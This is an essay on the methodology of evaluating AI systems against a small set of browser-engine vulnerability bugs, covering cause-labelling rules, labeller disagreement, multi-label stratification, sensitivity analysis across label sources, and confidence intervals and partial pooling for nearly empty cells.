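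The primary label is the one field that decides which stratum a bug belongs to. The evaluator should write the rule for it before running any model, so that the results can't influence the choice. For strata based on cause, the rule might be:

1. Use the earliest defect in the engine's code.
2. If the failure needs two defects, use the one that the developers corrected.
3. If the evidence doesn't reveal the cause, write "unknown". Don't use the memory error instead.

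For CVE-2019-17026, the second part selects the incorrect side-effect record rather than the handling of negative indices, because Mozilla corrected the record. This is partly a convention, but it lets two labellers reach the same answer without repeating the argument. The third part prevents a poorly documented compiler bug from being classified as a forgotten bounds check.

It helps to try the rule on a few bugs outside the set. If the labellers keep inventing exceptions, or if "unknown" becomes one of the largest strata, the evaluator should change the rule or look for better-documented bugs. A dated public copy of the final rule lets others confirm that the rule came before the results.

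### Two labellers and their disagreements

Two people should label every bug without seeing each other's answers or the AI system's results, because someone who only reviews an existing label may accept it too readily. Both should have the same evidence, so that any disagreements come from their judgement rather than from different records. MITRE recommends checking a CWE label with a colleague whose skills and experience are slightly different. A compiler engineer and someone who studies exploits would make a good pair, since each may notice steps that the other overlooks.

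A third person then settles the disagreements by applying the written rule and records a reason for each decision. The evaluator should keep both original labels alongside the final one. Otherwise, readers of the published set can't tell which bugs the specialists disagreed on.

When agreement is low in only one field, that field is usually poorly defined. If the third person nearly always sides with the same labeller, the other labeller may have misunderstood the rule, or the third person may share the habits of the labeller they side with. Having a newcomer relabel a few bugs would help show which explanation is right.

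The main obstacle is time. Ma and colleagues estimate several hours to days per bug, but that covers exploitation as well as the cause and patch, so labelling the cause alone may be quicker. Even at one working day per bug, two people who each label all 41 bugs would need 82 person-days in total.

Labellers can save time by tracing only some of the bugs in full. Suppose two labellers each spend an hour per bug on a first pass, about ten person-days in total, and disagree on 12 bugs. They then trace those 12 in full, along with five chosen at random from the bugs they agreed on. At one day per person for each bug, this takes another 34 person-days, for a total of about 44. The random five are necessary because both labellers may have misread the same patch. If tracing changes the label on even one of those five, the labellers should trace more.

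Lee and Brumley report that testing Claude Mythos Preview cost an average of $203.93 per attempt, so three attempts at each of 41 bugs cost about $25,000. Careful labelling may well cost more, but later tests can reuse the labels.

### Bugs that belong in two classes

Some evaluators may prefer not to force every bug into one stratum. The usual technique for data with several labels is iterative stratification. Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011), in *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, designed it for the slightly different problem of splitting a collection into parts with similar proportions of each label. An evaluator could use it to divide a challenge set into a public half for developing the test software and a private half for the final test.

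The method calculates how many examples of each label every part should receive. It starts with the label that has the fewest remaining examples and places each of them in the part that is furthest short of that label. If two parts are equally short, the example goes to the one that needs more examples overall, and any remaining tie is broken at random. The method updates the targets after each placement and moves to the next-rarest label once it has placed all the current label's examples. Rare labels come first because a poor division of a common label can be corrected later with other examples.

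Sechidis and colleagues compared iterative stratification with random division and with grouping examples by their exact combination of labels. Iterative stratification preserved the label proportions best in 10 of 13 datasets. Grouping by combination did best in the other three, which had few combinations relative to their size. When there were 0.39 or more combinations per example, grouping by combination performed close to random division. A set of 41 bugs would reach that level with only 16 combinations.

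Iterative stratification can make the two halves differ more in size. It also can't put a label in both halves if only one bug has that label. Because it balances labels one at a time, it can put most of the bugs labelled both "modelling" and "bounds" in the same half. *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Szymański and Kajdanowicz, 2017) extends the method to balance pairs of labels too.

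The method doesn't account for related bugs either. The grievance study keeps all the sentences from one post in the same part of the data. An evaluator should likewise keep bugs with the same underlying mistake together, such as CVE-2021-37975 and CVE-2021-37977, two similar errors in Chrome's garbage collectors. Otherwise, developers could tune the software on one bug and then test it on nearly the same one.

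Balanced halves still leave open which class should receive the credit when a system solves a bug with two labels. Consider an invented set of 12 bugs with three classes. "Modelling" means a side-effect modelling error, "bounds" a bounds error and "lifetime" a mistake about when to release memory. An AI system solved five of the bugs:

| Bug | Solved? | Patch label | Advisory label | Exploit label |
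|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Modelling | Bounds | Bounds |
| 2 | Yes | Modelling | Modelling | Bounds |
| 3 | Yes | Modelling | Modelling | Modelling |
| 4 | No | Modelling | Bounds | Modelling |
| 5 | Yes | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds |
| 6 | Yes | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds |
| 7 | No | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds |
| 8 | No | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds |
| 9 | No | Lifetime | Lifetime | Lifetime |
| 10 | No | Lifetime | Lifetime | Lifetime |
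| 11 | No | Lifetime | Lifetime | Lifetime |
| 12 | No | Lifetime | Bounds | Lifetime |

Bugs 1, 2, 4 and 12 each have two classes. The evaluator could put them in a separate "mixed" stratum. Alternatively, under fractional membership, each of the four could count as half a bug in each of its classes:

| Stratum | With a mixed stratum | With fractional membership |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 2.5 (80%) |
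| Bounds | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Lifetime | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 3.5 (0%) |
| Mixed | 2 of 4 (50%) | None |

A mixed stratum keeps doubtful bugs out of the other classes, but here it leaves only one modelling bug. In a real set, "mixed" could easily become the largest stratum. If it included every multi-step bug, and these were as common as in Ma and colleagues' traces (43 of 75), it would hold about 24 bugs in a 41-bug set. The other strata would mostly contain bugs with short, simple chains, so they might look easier than the classes really are.

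Fractional membership keeps every bug and still adds up to 12, but the half weights are arbitrary because both labels may fully apply to the same bug. The strata also share bugs, so their scores aren't independent and the usual confidence intervals for comparing them don't apply. The choice of label source matters in this example, but the fractional scores don't show that.

A single primary label is usually better for the main result. A mixed stratum is worth adding if the evaluator is specifically interested in bugs with two labels, for example to test long trigger chains.

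### Recomputing results under each label source

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation under different reasonable assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. Here, the evaluator keeps the system's results, replaces all the labels with those from one source, and recalculates the score for each class. This doesn't require any new test runs, so it costs very little once the labels exist. For the 12 invented bugs, the scores are:

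| Class | Patch labels | Advisory labels | Exploit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Bounds | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Lifetime | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The system does better on bounds bugs than on lifetime bugs under every label source, by 43 to 67 points. Whether it does better on modelling bugs than on bounds bugs depends on the source. It scores 25 points higher on modelling bugs under the patch labels and 57 points higher under the advisory labels, but 17 points lower under the exploit labels.

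Using one source at a time doesn't cover every possibility, because the patch might be right about one bug and the exploit right about another. Four bugs have two possible labels each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the set. The system scores at least 33 points higher on bounds bugs than on lifetime bugs in all 16. It scores lower on modelling bugs than on bounds bugs in only two of them, both of which count bugs 1 and 2 as "bounds" and bug 4 as "modelling". (Two out of 16 is not a probability, since some of these labellings may be much more plausible than others.)

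More tracing would be worthwhile for bugs 1 and 2, because confirming that either is a modelling error would rule out the reversal. Tracing bug 12 further could not change either conclusion. If the labellers trace more bugs at this stage, they should follow the original rule without knowing which answer would help, and the evaluator should publish the results from before and after the extra tracing.

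Sources often have no label for some bugs. If the evaluator leaves those bugs out, each source's column covers a different set of bugs, and scores may differ because of the missing bugs rather than the labels. It is better to calculate the range of scores on the bugs that every source labels, and report the full set separately under the primary label.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports a conclusion that held up under a similar check. It compared the results of 15 language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, under three weightings fixed in advance. One weighted all subjects equally, one weighted them by their number of questions, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models' scores changed, but their ranking didn't. This is encouraging for rankings of whole systems, although the study only reweighted subjects and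 didn't move questions between them. Comparisons between classes of engine bug are probably more fragile, because relabelling changes which bugs are in each class.

A conclusion that holds after relabelling can still be due to chance. Under the patch labels, the system solved two of the four bounds bugs and none of the four lifetime bugs. If every pair of those eight bugs had been equally likely to be the two solved, both would have been in the same class 43% of the time. The set's twelve bugs can illustrate the method, but they are far too few to establish a difference between classes.

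### The problem of nearly empty cells

The main objection to recording several fields is that a challenge set is too small to use them. If an evaluator divides 41 bugs by four components and three types of memory error, the 12 resulting cells will average 3.4 bugs each, and some will probably have one bug or none.

The usual formula for confidence intervals assumes a large sample, so it is unreliable with so few bugs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. If a system fails all three bugs in a cell, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the system could never succeed. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends along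 with simple Bayesian intervals, runs from 0% to 56%.

One could answer the objection by using only the primary label for the main comparison. With four components, each stratum would then have about ten bugs. That is better, but a system that solved five of ten would still have a Wilson interval from 24% to 76%, so the comparison would reveal only large differences.

Evaluators who need the smaller cells can use partial pooling, which lets each cell borrow information from the others. A simple version is

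pooled score = (s + k × m) / (n + k)

where s is the number of bugs solved in the cell, n is the number of bugs in it, m is the success rate over the whole set, and k determines how strongly the method pulls each cell towards that rate. With an overall rate of 40% and k = 6, the results look like this:

| Bugs in the cell | Solved | Raw score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 34% |
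| 3 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 12 | 9 | 75% | 63% |

The cell with three bugs has the best raw score, but the cell with 12 bugs has the best pooled score because it has more evidence. A full hierarchical model uses the differences between cells to estimate how strongly to pool the scores, and also gives an uncertainty for each cell.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software for hierarchical models, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A later study using the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on a test of AI agents, while methods that ignored the grouping of the data were biased. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026)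 also favours partial pooling over treating groups as identical or unrelated, especially when they have uneven amounts of data.

Pooling requires extra assumptions. Users of HiBayES have to choose prior distributions, which express what they consider plausible before seeing the data, and then check that the model fits. NIST similarly found in its publication AI 800-3 that a related kind of model estimates uncertainty more efficiently when the model is well specified, but relies on more assumptions about the data, only some of which an evaluator can check.

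These assumptions matter most in the smallest cells. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tested two pooling methods on simulated school assessments. In cells with three or fewer students, the method that pulled estimates strongly towards the overall average was accurate, but largely because the simulation had placed the true values near that average. The true scores for different kinds of engine bug may not be so close together. If a rare kind of compiler error is much harder than the others, two or three examples won't be enough to move its estimate far from the average, and the pooled score won't show the difference the evaluator wanted to find.

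An evaluator could also replace class with measured difficulty by running several older models on each bug and recording how far they get, perhaps using the 16 capabilities in ExploitBench. This would score every bug on one scale and avoid arguments about labels. Each bug would need several attempts, though, because a single attempt could make an easier bug look hard. Lee and Brumley report that when at least one attempt at a bug gained a foothold inside the sandbox, only about 60% to 80% of the attempts at that bug did. The models used to measure difficulty should also differ from the ones under test, or the result will be circular.

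Grouping bugs by difficulty is useful for testing whether a new system can solve harder bugs than an older one. Questions about causes still require grouping by class, because a hard range-analysis error and a hard garbage-collector bug may require quite different skills. For a set of about 40 bugs, it is probably best to report results along one axis chosen in advance, with Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and to treat pooled results for smaller cells as suggestions for what to test next.

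### What a published set should disclose

Other researchers can check or regroup the results if the evaluator publishes the following, none of which requires releasing an exploit:

- The question, the rule for the primary label, and the date on which the evaluator fixed them.
- How the evaluator found and selected the bugs, including how many candidates failed each requirement.
- For each bug, the vulnerable and fixed versions, the build, and the four fields with their sources, dates and confidence.
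- Both labellers' original answers, the final label, the reason for any decision between them, and the level of agreement for each field.
- The number of bugs in every stratum, including "unknown" and "mixed".
- The result of every attempt at every bug, with the model version, the test date, the limits on time or turns, and the software around the model.
- Which bug each successful attempt used, and how the evaluator checked this.
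- The class results under each label source, the range for each comparison, and any conclusion that reverses.
- The method behind the confidence intervals, and the assumptions behind any pooling.
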